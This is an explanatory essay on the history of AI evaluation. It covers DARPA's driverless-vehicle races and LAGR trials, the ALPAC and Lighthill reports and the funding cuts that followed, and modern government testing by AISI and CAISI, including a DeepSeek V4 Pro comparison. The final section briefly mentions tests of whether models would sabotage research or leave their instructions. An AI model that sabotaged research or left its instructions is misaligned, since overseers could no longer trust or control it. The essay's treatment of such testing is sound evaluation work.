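That gap between test and use persists. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) point out in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that some systems with impressive test results still struggle when people use them for other purposes. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison of current speech recognisers, reports speed as well as word error rate. The systems with the best average accuracy in English are slower than some rivals, much as in 1998, and specialising a model for English often makes it worse at other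 languages.

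## What did DARPA's robot vehicle races and field trials show?

DARPA could compare speech recognisers by sending every laboratory the same recordings, but it had to compare driverless vehicles on real ground. From 2004 it did this in two ways. The Grand Challenge was a race across the Mojave Desert for a single large prize. No vehicle got further than 7.4 miles in the first race, but 19 months later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Learning Applied to Ground Robots (LAGR), a research programme that also began in 2004, tested identical robots on short courses about once a month. LAGR attracted much less attention than the Grand Challenge, but it measured progress better.

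### The 2004 race

Congress wanted a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), researchers were tackling increasingly hard terrain with very slow vehicles, assuming better computers would speed them up later. DARPA wanted average speeds of 15 to 20 mph. It offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest over 142 miles from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada, in under ten hours. Teams could not spend federal money on their entries.

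Of the 106 teams that applied, 21 took part in a qualifying event, and eight of their vehicles completed its 1.4-mile obstacle course. DARPA accepted 15 vehicles for the race on 13 March 2004. Two teams withdrew beforehand and four vehicles got no further than the starting area, although 15 is usually given as the number of starters.

Carnegie Mellon's Red Team did best, but its vehicle veered off a mountain switchback at mile 7.4 and got caught on a bank of earth. Another vehicle stopped on a steep hill with its engine running because it did not apply enough throttle. A third got stuck on a football-sized rock after a pause to let a tow truck through, and a fourth flipped over at its first right-angle turn.

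The best vehicle in DARPA's 2004 Grand Challenge covered 5 per cent of the course, and the median starter covered three-quarters of a mile. John Nagle, who worked on one of the entries, called the results "rather disappointing" (Nagle, 2004). Twenty years earlier, DARPA had hired a contractor to build its first driverless land vehicle. A funder with only these facts could reasonably have decided that a desert crossing was still decades away and spent the money on something else.

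DARPA told Congress that the event was a success. The stated goals were to get more people working on driverless vehicles, to reach talent that the Defense Department didn't usually attract, and to speed up the technology's development. As evidence for the first two, DARPA cited more than 450 television news segments, 45 million website hits and over 200 emails from people interested in the next race. For the third, it cited 20 technologies that experts had picked out as noteworthy, including "Environmentally conscious design" and three that were only concepts.

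This is weak evidence of progress, because the television crews would have come even if the vehicles had been 30 years away from finishing. DARPA had better reasons to try again. It had not had to award the prize, and the teams had paid for their own vehicles, so a second attempt was cheap. The failures were also more encouraging than the distances the vehicles covered, though this is easier to see in hindsight. They had many different causes, and some, such as locked brakes and too little throttle, were ordinary faults that engineers know how to fix. In June 2004 DARPA announced another race, with the prize doubled to $2 million.

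### The 2005 race

This time 195 teams applied. DARPA (2006) reported to Congress that its staff visited 118 of them and watched each vehicle make three runs over a standard 200-metre course. They invited 43 teams to a longer qualifying event and chose 23 for the race on 8 October 2005.

Five vehicles finished the 132 miles, four of them within ten hours. Stanford University's Stanley won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 8 seconds, an average of 19.1 mph, and beat the Red Team by about 11 minutes. The fifth, a huge truck called TerraMax, averaged 10.2 mph and spent the night parked in the desert with its engine on. DARPA wrote that all but one of the 23 vehicles beat the 2004 record, although its own results list the second-shortest distance as 7 miles, which is about equal to the record.

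DARPA thought the race was largely a software contest, since every vehicle was mechanically able to finish. Stanford's entry, Stanley, was a Volkswagen with lasers, a camera, radar and six computers in the boot. The Stanford team formed in July 2004, had a rough version of the whole system running by December, and then drove it for many hundreds of miles. DARPA gave much of the credit to software that learned from repeated exposure to recognize passable ground in a vehicle's sensor data.

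The course had changed too. In 2004 the four best vehicles all stopped between miles 5.2 and 7.4, at least three of them in steep terrain. The 2005 route started on a dry lake bed and had its narrow mountain pass at the end. A vehicle only as good as those of 2004 would probably have gone further in 2005, so the distances reached by the 2005 vehicles that broke down exaggerate the improvement. The easier start can't explain the five finishers, because they also got through the pass.

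### A route supplied in advance

In both races, DARPA gave teams the route as a series of *waypoints*, positions for the vehicle to pass through, and set speed limits along it. In 2005 it kept the route secret until two hours before the start so that nobody could rehearse. But once a team had loaded the waypoints, its vehicle did not have to work out where to go, only to follow the route at a safe speed and steer around obstacles. Driving the whole route at the speed limits would have taken about six hours, so Stanley was within an hour of the best possible time.

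In *How DARPA Structures Its Robotics Programs to Improve Locomotion and Navigation*, Jackel, Hackett and colleagues (2007) described the 2005 race as road driving, with waypoints accurate to a few metres and few obstacles on the path. They wrote that robots still did badly in rough country with widely spaced waypoints. DARPA had known this when it designed the contest. A chart in its 2004 report puts unimproved roads with dense waypoints at the bottom of a scale of difficulty, well below off-road driving with no waypoints.

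DARPA concluded that the finishers had shown "conclusively" that driverless vehicles could cross rugged terrain at useful speeds. That is fair for a supply convoy on an already surveyed route, which is the mission DARPA said the course represented, but it doesn't mean the vehicles could have found their own way. A later programme, RACER, began in 2021 with that aim. DARPA reports that RACER's vehicles can drive off-road at useful speeds without GPS or a pre-mapped route. According to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026), DARPA said in January 2026 that these results fulfilled the original promise of the Grand Challenge, more than 20 years after the first race.

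### One race and a rate of progress

Even on a fixed course, a race that vehicles either finish or don't is a bad way to measure how fast a field is improving. Suppose a vehicle has a race-ending failure once every $m$ miles on average, and that a failure is equally likely on every mile. Its chance of finishing a course of $L$ miles is

$$P=e^{-L/m}$$

The table shows what happens on a 142-mile course if engineers double the distance between failures every year.

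| Year | Average miles between failures | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | About 1 in 600 million |
| 2 | 14 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 3 | 28 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 56 | 8% |
| 5 | 112 | 28% |
| 6 | 224 | 53% |

The vehicle improves at the same rate throughout, but a funder who looks only at whether it finishes will probably see several years of failure and then a sudden breakthrough. The exact percentages don't matter much, because real failures cluster on the hard stretches, but any long course that a vehicle must complete without a single serious mistake will hide early progress.

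Distance covered is more informative than pass or fail, but each vehicle ran only once, so luck mattered a lot. The next table shows the ten teams that entered a single vehicle in 2004 and raced again in 2005. For teams with two vehicles in 2005, it gives the better result.

| Team | Miles in 2004 | Miles in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Red Team | 7.4 | 132 |
| Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 | 26 |
| Golem Group | 5.2 | 22 |
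| Caltech | 1.3 | 8 |
| TerraMax | 1.2 | 132 |
| CIMAR | 0.45 | 14 |
| ENSCO | 0.2 | 81 |
| Axion Racing | 0 | 66 |
| Virginia Tech | 0 | 44 |
| CajunBot | 0 | 17 |

Except for the Red Team's, the distances that teams drove in 2004 barely predicted who would do well later. An official who had used them to decide which teams to support would have picked Caltech over ENSCO, Axion and Virginia Tech, all of which went on to do better than Caltech.

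The qualifying event in 2005 was probably better evidence than the race. Each team could make at least three runs over a 2.5-mile course with a steep hill and a tunnel that blocked GPS. Of the 43 vehicles, 23 finished at least one run but only five finished all three. A single attempt could not have shown how reliable the vehicles were. DARPA also found that the vehicles that did well in the qualifying event did well in the desert race.

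### LAGR

In LAGR, a robot received the position of a goal and had to find its own way there across country, a problem that the waypoints had mostly removed. DARPA had already tried a stricter kind of field trial in an earlier programme, PerceptOR. *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish and colleagues, 2007) describes six experiments in which independent testers ran the vehicles over courses that the operators could not see beforehand.

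LAGR extended this approach. According to Jackel and colleagues, who helped run the program, DARPA gave each of eight teams two identical robots, which weighed 100 kg and saw mainly through pairs of cameras. The robots came with the *baseline*, working navigation software from PerceptOR that was the state of the art in 2004. Teams could replace any part of it with their own code. Each month they sent their code to a government team, which loaded it onto its own robots and ran them on a new course about 100 metres long. According to NYU, one of the participants, each robot made three runs and could use what it had learned on the earlier ones.

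The testers also ran the baseline on every course. A team's score was its speed divided by the baseline's speed:

$$\text{score}=\frac{v_{\text{team}}}{v_{\text{baseline}}}$$

If the baseline takes 200 seconds to reach the goal and a team's code takes 125, the score is 1.6. Suppose the next month's course has thicker bushes, and the times rise to 400 and 250 seconds. The team's robot is half as fast as before, but the score is still 1.6 because the harder course slowed both programs equally. DARPA's speech tests had lacked a correction like this when NIST changed the recordings from year to year.

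A team had to be 10 per cent faster than the baseline on two of the last three tests to enter the second 18-month phase. DARPA set this pass mark low so that teams could try risky methods that might not be ready in time. The mark was also fixed, so teams were not competing for places and were willing to share code. All eight teams passed, with scores from 1.2 to 2.2, so DARPA could learn a lot about which methods were working from the scores but almost nothing from who passed.

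The target for LAGR's second phase was three times the baseline speed. Yann LeCun, who led NYU's team, said in Scientific American's *No Directions Required* that the best systems ended up 2.5 times as fast as the baseline. By that figure, robots had become much faster in three years, but LAGR missed its target. LeCun said it was hard to tell whether people would see the programme as a great success or a failure, and researchers did not know whether DARPA would pay for more.

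The score depended partly on which obstacles the testers chose, since a course with an obstacle that trapped the baseline would make any team that had solved that one problem look better than it was. The score also couldn't show whether a robot was good enough to be useful, though some of the tests gave better evidence of that. In the final round, the testers put a goal directly behind a dead end made of plastic barriers, and many teams' robots could not see far enough ahead to avoid driving in. After two runs, they had usually mapped the barrier and went around it. Konolige, Agrawal and colleagues (2009), in *Mapping, Navigation, and Learning for Off-Road Traversal*, wrote that they could typically give their robot a goal several hundred metres away and expect it to get there.

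Jackel and colleagues claim that LAGR cut the time needed to double off-road speed from ten years to less than three. I would treat this claim cautiously, since the ten-year figure comes from different vehicles on different ground.

### How long until a robot chauffeur?

Shortly before the first race, DARPA asked NIST how much time and money it would take to build a "robot chauffeur" that drove as well as a person. Albus, Evans and colleagues (2003) tried four methods of estimating this in *Achieving Intelligent Performance in Autonomous Driving*.

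| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate from the Army's best experimental vehicle | 15 more years at current funding |
| Break driving into tasks and cost them | $300–400 million; about 20 years at current funding |
| Compare computers with the human brain | Minimal human-level driving by 2010 or 2011 |
| Poll researchers | 15–20 years and about $500 million |

The second method started from a government manual for driving instructors, which listed 1,339 relevant tasks. NIST estimated that a vehicle would need 129 sets of rules for its behaviour, which two people could write in a year. But the vehicle would also have to recognise about 10,000 conditions around it, and the sensors and software for perception alone would cost $100 million or more. NIST thought that with enough money the whole job could be done "possibly as soon as 2010".

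The poll took place at a meeting of DARPA's robotics researchers in April 2003. In the first round, the median estimates were 15 years and $350 million, but answers varied widely. Answers agreed more closely in the second round because NIST had told everyone to assume about $500 million over the next ten years, and the median cost estimate was then $500 million. NIST had also made the question harder, changing it from driving well enough to get a licence to driving at full speed on difficult terrain as well as in cities.

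Some researchers rejected the exercise. Ron Arkin of Georgia Tech called the question "ill-posed", compared it to setting a timetable for curing cancer, and worried that missed forecasts could devastate the field. Others thought the answer depended on driving conditions. John Feddema of Sandia, a government laboratory, expected human-level driving much sooner in ideal weather and very structured surroundings.

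Feddema's distinction has held up well. By September 2026, Alphabet's Waymo was running driverless taxis in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). State data show 1,528,823 driverless rides that month in California alone (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). But the taxis work only within set areas, while NIST's definition of the job included snow, mud and off-road trails. Waymo enlarged its service areas by nearly 250 square miles across five markets in October (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). When it opened its Dallas service to everyone in August, it had not yet started driverless testing on the city's freeways (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

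Fifteen to twenty years from 2003 is 2018 to 2023, so the poll was roughly right about when a limited robot chauffeur would arrive, but too optimistic about the full version. The 2010 date depended on extra money, so nobody properly tested it. The cost estimate looks much worse. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about four times what NIST's poll had suggested for the entire job. That loss includes other businesses and the expense of running a taxi service, and a dollar bought more in 2003, but those differences are unlikely to explain the gap, since the loss covers only one quarter.

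## Did poor evaluation cause the funding cuts?

Histories of AI often describe an *AI winter* as a slump in which researchers promise too much, an outside expert writes a harsh report, and funding disappears for years. This account fits British AI fairly well, although the Research Council seems to have had doubts before Lighthill wrote his report. It only partly fits American machine translation, because several projects had ended before ALPAC reported. It fits DARPA badly, because the agency kept funding its main university laboratories at almost the same level and mostly changed what it asked of them.

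Even where a report did lead to cuts, poor evaluation caused them only if a better evaluation would have led to a different decision. Machine translation was bad in 1966, and a perfect test would have shown that too.

### Translation before and after ALPAC

Hutchins warns against exaggerating ALPAC's effect. Some American projects had ended before the committee reported in November 1966, and others continued for years afterward.

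| University | End of the project or its funding |
|---|---|
| Washington | 1962 |
| Michigan | 1962 |
| Georgetown | 1963 |
| Harvard | 1964 |
| Wayne State | 1972 |
| Texas | 1975 (revived in 1978 with money from Siemens) |

Work at Washington and Michigan had stopped and Georgetown's money had run out before ALPAC first met in April 1964, so ALPAC can't have been the cause. Georgetown's sponsors may have made their own judgment of its work. When the Georgetown group tried to produce usable translations in 1962, after eight years of work, humans had to correct them. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. Georgetown received no funding after 1963.

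The twenty-year gap in substantial funding is harder to explain without ALPAC. Hutchins writes that researchers kept quiet about their interest in machine translation for years afterwards. In 1984 a conference panel discussed whether there might be "another ALPAC", and in 1989 a Japanese survey discussed Japan's systems in light of ALPAC's recommendations. The agencies had probably begun to lose patience before 1966, but the report made it much harder for anyone to start again.

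Work that continued elsewhere gives a rough idea of what the American agencies missed. Peter Toma left the Georgetown project in 1962 and founded a company. Its experimental system, a forerunner of Systran, was probably one of the four that ALPAC quoted from. The US Air Force began using Systran to translate Russian in 1970, and the European Commission bought a version in 1976.

The Air Force is the better comparison because it was one of the customers ALPAC had studied and had the same language to translate. It adopted Systran four years after ALPAC saw no prospect of useful machine translation. This doesn't show that ALPAC had the costs wrong, because the Air Force was replacing an older machine, whereas ALPAC had compared machines with cheap human translators.

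Martin Lam, the civil servant who defended the choice of an outsider to review AI, had worked at the Commission for two years. In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Lam (1990) reported that Systran conveyed the meaning of official documents reasonably well, in a style "not always worse than the original". People still had to edit its output, and it had once translated "satellite channel" for him as "Manche de satellite" (*la Manche* is the English Channel).

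Lam also explained that the Commission was paying for Eurotra, a more ambitious system, because the potential savings were large enough to justify the bet even though success was unlikely. The same reasoning gives a different answer for the agencies that ALPAC advised. Suppose another $20 million of research had a one-in-ten chance of halving the American government's translation bill of $13 million a year. The expected saving is $650,000 a year, so the research would take about 31 years to pay for itself. If ten customers of that size stood to benefit, it would take about three years.

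ALPAC considered only the US government's need for translation. Considering other users' needs might have saved the American programme, though a more accurate test of translation quality probably would not have.

### Who lost money in Britain?

Britain offers the clearest comparison of events before and after an evaluation. In June 1972 the Science Research Council published a review of computing research by its own committee, which named machine intelligence as one of three long-range topics that should get more support. Replying to Lam in *Lighthill 17 years on*, Donald Michie (1990) points out that the Council had formally endorsed this review and that Lighthill's report never went before the full Council. Lighthill finished his report in July 1972. Edinburgh's robot project ended in February 1973, and the Council published his report that April.

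If the report ended the robot project, it must have done so before it was published, when officials were passing it around government departments.

Michie treats this sequence as a reversal that Lighthill caused. But Michie had run the robot project, so he was hardly neutral, and his account changed. In 1973 he complained that Lighthill had not asked to see the robot, but in 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see it and had not wanted anyone to run or explain it.

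The report may also not have been the original cause of the cuts. According to Michie, Flowers had read the official review in draft before he asked Lighthill for another opinion, which suggests he was dissatisfied with it. The steer that Agar found in the archives suggests the same. If the Council's doubts led to both the report and the cuts, Lighthill may have supplied the justification for a decision that was already likely.

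*Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) gives another cause, quarrels among Edinburgh's senior staff. Jim Howe, who took over one of the groups there in 1970 and later ran the department, writes that the Council invited Lighthill to review the field because it had heard about these quarrels. A review of AI worldwide was an odd way to deal with a personnel problem at one university.

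Lam has a plausible explanation of how one report could still matter a great deal. He once served on a government research board and a jury during the same period. Neither group formed a view on its own, and both were grateful when someone expressed a strong one. He thinks Lighthill's report had this effect on the scientific establishment, particularly on the great majority who had not read it.

The damage at Edinburgh was uneven. In 1974 a university committee reviewed the four AI groups and recommended keeping the research but reorganising it.

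| Group in 1973 | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence (Michie) | The robot project had ended; Michie moved to a separate research unit |
| Computational Logic (Bernard Meltzer) | Meltzer became the first head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, and work on automated reasoning continued |
| Bionics Research Laboratory (Howe) | Howe continued his work on children's learning and became head of the department in 1977 |
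| Theoretical Psychology (Christopher Longuet-Higgins) | Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex University |

Robotics, which Lighthill had criticised most, did worst, but research on logic did well. The version of Prolog that David Warren built at Edinburgh in these years strongly influenced Japan's Fifth Generation project. Michie's description of a "wholesale shut-down" is therefore too strong for Edinburgh as a whole, though he also reports that most of the AI scientists who lost their jobs found new ones overseas.

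Williams (2024) describes the years after the report as lean, and notes that Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by 1979. The department shrank partly because Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin, who worked on the theory of computation, transferred to the university's computer scientists that year. The Research Council's grant records would be better evidence than staff numbers, because they could show what each group received before and after 1973, and whether the rest of computing did any better.

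British AI recovered in the early 1980s. In October 1982 Roger Needham, who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, wrote a new review of the field in Britain with the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer. According to Agar, they recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The department then grew from 4 academics to 15 under the Alvey programme. Howe attributes the change of mood to practical successes, especially expert systems, while Lam attributes it mostly to the Japanese project.

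Alvey's officials still avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and paid for "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" instead. Michie thinks this made it harder to fund subjects that did not fit the new label, such as machine learning.

### DARPA changed what it wanted

DARPA's priorities began to change several years before Lighthill wrote. Lawrence Roberts became head of its computing office in 1969 and set up a formal AI programme with its own budget line. The change meant more reporting, and Roberts had to justify the spending to the Defense Department and Congress.

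In November 1969 Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. The National Research Council links it to the Vietnam War and to public concern that the military dominated university science. The rule covered every subject, and several of the department's basic computing programmes moved to the National Science Foundation as a result. AI research could lose military money under this rule even if everyone agreed it was going well.

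Lighthill's report led the Defense Department to set up a panel, the American Study Group, to assess DARPA's AI programme. The panel included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions as Lighthill. Its work informed George Heilmeier, then a senior defence research official and later DARPA's director.

DARPA then moved money from robotics to research with a definite military purpose. This hurt SRI, which had built a mobile robot called Shakey. The National Research Council thinks SRI's achievements in planning and computer vision were real and lasting, but SRI still faced criticism once DARPA expected something else.

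People disagree about how much of this Lighthill's report caused. James Fleck, who studied the history of the field, wrote that the report considerably sharpened the focus of AI research. Saul Amarel, an American AI researcher, said "it didn't affect this country". The cut to robotics could have had either cause, since Lighthill had singled out robots for criticism, but a robot like Shakey was also hard to defend to an official who wanted military uses soon.

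Heilmeier expected anyone proposing a programme to answer a list of questions, which DARPA still uses. Applicants have to explain their goal without jargon, describe existing methods and where those fall short, and give reasons for expecting their own idea to do better. They also have to say who cares about the result, what could go wrong, how much money and time they need, and which mid-term and final "exams" would reveal whether the work is on track.

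Only the last question is about testing. A project can pass its final exam and still lose its funding because of its cost or a poor answer to "Who cares?" J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of DARPA's computing office, thought something like this happened to the speech programme in 1976. He said it had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it".

The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not stop "or even diminish much". The agency asked for more interim reports and more tangible results, and researchers came to feel constrained, which is a different complaint from having no money. The council used few agency records and gives no yearly figures for the 1970s, so DARPA may have made moderate cuts. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with a general American AI winter in that decade.

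### The late 1980s

Many histories date another AI winter to the late 1980s, when Strategic Computing was in trouble. The table shows the National Research Council's yearly figures for federal spending on basic AI research during this period, in millions of dollars.

| Source of money | 1984 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 21.6 | 44 | 36 |
| Rest of the Defense Department | 10.5 | 15 | 15 |
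| Other federal agencies | 12 | 26.5 | 35 |
| Total | 44.1 | 85.5 | 86 |

DARPA cut its funding for basic AI research by 18 per cent in 1988. This hurt researchers who depended on DARPA, but other agencies made up the difference for the field as a whole.

Later funding figures depend on which budget lines are counted as AI. DARPA's information sciences budget, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996. But DARPA also paid for AI under other headings, including an applied programme for intelligent systems and software that received about $60 million in 1995.

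The companies that sold special computers for LISP, then AI's main programming language, collapsed. Sun Microsystems and others had improved ordinary workstations so quickly that customers no longer needed the very expensive LISP machines. The collapse was part of the slump, but no government evaluation caused it.

### Telling the explanations apart

The usual explanations for these cuts are bad measurement, a changed mandate, a tight budget and overpromising by researchers. More than one can be true, but they lead to different predictions.

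If money was simply short, AI should have shrunk about as much as everything else the agency paid for. Let $A_0$ and $A_1$ be spending on AI before and after the cut, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ spending on the rest of the agency's research. The part of the change that is specific to AI is

$$E=A_1-A_0\,\frac{R_1}{R_0}$$

Suppose AI funding falls from $10 million to $6 million while funding for other research falls 20%, from $40 million to $32 million. The same percentage cut would have left AI with $8 million, so $E$ is −$2 million, and only half of AI's $4 million loss needs an explanation specific to AI.

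If a changed mandate caused the cuts, research without an immediate use should have suffered in every subject, including those nobody had criticised. The Mansfield Amendment had this effect. Overpromising, by contrast, should have done most harm to the groups that made the boldest forecasts. Georgetown fits that explanation, since Leon Dostert talked in 1954 of success within three to five years and the project's funding ended nine years later. But government-funded projects at Washington and Michigan ended even earlier, so testing the explanation would require knowing what those groups had promised.

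If poor evaluations caused the cuts, the cuts should have come after the evaluations and spared similar work whose sponsors ignored them. The worst evaluations should also have done the most damage, but the more careful of these two was followed by the longer cut. ALPAC ran careful tests of translation quality, and substantial American funding for machine translation then stopped for about twenty years. The Lighthill report included no tests, and British AI recovered in about ten years. Two cases don't prove much, but they don't support the idea that better testing would have led to milder cuts.

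The best evidence would be letters and minutes in which officials gave their reasons, especially any written before the evaluators gave their verdict. Agar found some of these records for Britain. Similar papers from the CIA, which funded Georgetown's project, might show whether its officials had given up on machine translation by 1963 or just wanted to spend the money on something else.

A funder can also lose interest without any public verdict. IBM had helped start the field in the 1950s, but an internal report from about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, and the company's interest declined.

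Overpromising and bad evaluation also overlap. Poor evaluation may have done more to create the boom than to end it. The 1954 demonstration, which used hand-picked sentences, helped Georgetown win the CIA's money. If disappointment caused the cuts of the 1960s, that demonstration contributed more to them than ALPAC's tests did.

### Right about the systems, wrong about the prospects

A verdict can be wrong about how well existing systems work, or only about what will follow. The table sorts the main verdicts in hindsight. Lam is the source for the state of the art in 1990.

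| Verdict | On the systems of the time | On the prospects |
|---|---|---|
| ALPAC on translation, 1966 | Right: the output was poor | Too pessimistic: Systran was in use by 1970 |
| Lighthill on translation, 1972 | Right | Wrong: he doubted it would be commercially viable, but several systems were on sale by 1990 |
| Lighthill on speech recognition, 1972 | Right: it worked only with very small vocabularies | Wrong: he saw hope only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits |
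| Lighthill on reading print, 1972 | Right: there had been good progress | Right: products were on sale by 1990 |
| Lighthill on general-purpose robots, 1972 | Right | Right for the rest of the century |
| Some DARPA managers on speech understanding, 1976 | Wrong: Harpy had met the written targets | No clear forecast |

Only the DARPA managers were wrong about the systems themselves, and clearer test rules could have prevented their mistake. Better tests of the same systems would not have corrected the forecasts about translation and speech.

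Lam thought Lighthill had probably got more right than wrong. He attributed some of Lighthill's errors to underestimating how much human knowledge could limit the combinatorial explosion. By 1990 the computer company DEC was configuring its products with expert systems that had about 20,000 to 30,000 rules. But these systems worked in one narrow field, as Lighthill would have expected.

Lighthill's critics could answer that his forecasts came true because he had stopped the research. Lam rejected this because AI research was worldwide and most of it had continued without British help. Michie replied that this was no comfort to British researchers or to the sponsors who had funded them for ten years. Both are right, because Lam was defending Lighthill's forecasts, which work in other countries could test, while Michie was attacking Lighthill's advice, which was meant to help the field but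 harmed it.

In 1990, 17 years after Lighthill's report, Lam still considered its judgement of speech recognition valid because no system for continuous speech had reached the market. He had a strong feeling that practical use was far away, but Dragon's dictation program went on sale seven years later.

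## How do governments test AI capabilities now, and do the old faults recur?

Companies now build the most capable AI models with private money, so governments rarely test them to decide whether to renew a grant. Officials want to know whether a model could help someone break into computers or make a chemical weapon, whether it stays within its instructions, and how far behind foreign rivals are. Governments still test some AI as buyers. For example, NIST lists an agreement for its AI testing centre to help evaluate models for federal purchasing.

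### The British and American testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was set up in November 2023 and tries to test the leading companies' models before release. In May 2024, AISI reported that it was testing models' hacking ability, chemical and biological knowledge, ability to act independently, and safeguards. It has since added studies of persuasion and of whether models would sabotage research.

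AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on the companies' goodwill. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers developers its expertise and says it does not want to impose requirements on them.

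The American centre belongs to NIST, which ran DARPA's speech tests. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. SSTI, which follows American science policy, reported in 2025 that CAISI would work through voluntary agreements with developers. The White House's 2026 framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). Scale AI, one of the centre's outside partners, published a test of risks in chemistry in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

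### How far behind was DeepSeek?

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, each at a very high or maximum reasoning setting. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, except in the last row.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
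|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | No result | 46 |
| Maths (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Maths (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
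| Maths (SMT 2025) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Estimated overall capability | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculated the bottom row by treating the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. If model $i$ has capability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance of success is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

A computer finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales them so that each extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 460 points, so its odds are about 12 times as high ($3^{460/200}$). On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

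CAISI's method largely fixes a fault of the 1976 speech tests, which had no common measure of task difficulty. It provides one as long as enough models attempt the same tasks. But it also reduces each model to a single number, which hides differences between skills. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests but did much worse at hacking. For an official who cares mainly about hacking, the first row is more useful than the last.

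DeepSeek's published results put V4 level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. They used different tests. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, and two of them, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, used tasks that are not public. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Readers can't tell from the table whether DeepSeek had trained on the public tests. All four models scored at least 90 per cent in maths, which left hardly any room for a gap between them.

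A US agency has an interest in finding that a Chinese model is behind. CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, which NIST published in 2025, mainly found that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The 2026 evaluation found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. Because CAISI published a result in DeepSeek's favour, its other findings are more believable, although the comparison covered only one American model and only tasks that both models had solved.

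AISI looked at hacking alone and found a shorter lag. It reported in July 2026 that V4 Pro and another open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

When progress speeds up, open models can fall further behind in ability even as their lag in months shrinks. Suppose the length of task that the best model can complete doubles every eight months, and an open model is eight months behind. The best model can then do tasks twice as long. If the doubling time falls to four months and the lag to six, the best model can do tasks $2^{6/4}$, or about 2.8, times as long. AISI found that progress on its hacking tasks had been speeding up, so this may partly explain the shorter lag.

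### The effort behind a score

*Elicitation* means the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. It matters more now than when DARPA tested speech recognisers, because modern models can often solve harder problems if they have more time. CAISI limited each model to a million weighted *tokens* (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on the hacking test and PortBench, and to half a million on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, software and token limits.

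Testing models under the same limit makes a comparison fair, but it can hide what a model is capable of. AISI found that raising the limits changed both the scores and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. A low score under a tight limit is weak evidence that a model is safe, because an attacker with more money can let it run for longer.

Scores also depended on test conditions in the 1970s, when Hearsay-II made far more errors with a less restrictive grammar. A government choosing between suppliers can compare their models using the same set-up, unless it plans to adapt each model as carefully as its developer would. If it is worried about misuse, it needs to know what a model can do with expert help and a large budget.

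Tests also go out of date quickly. AISI found in 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step simulated attacks, and once models can do that, the simulation is of little use for measuring how much better the next one is. CAISI's three maths tests are already close to useless for ranking the best models. DARPA also had to replace its speech tests as systems improved, but it usually had years to do so.

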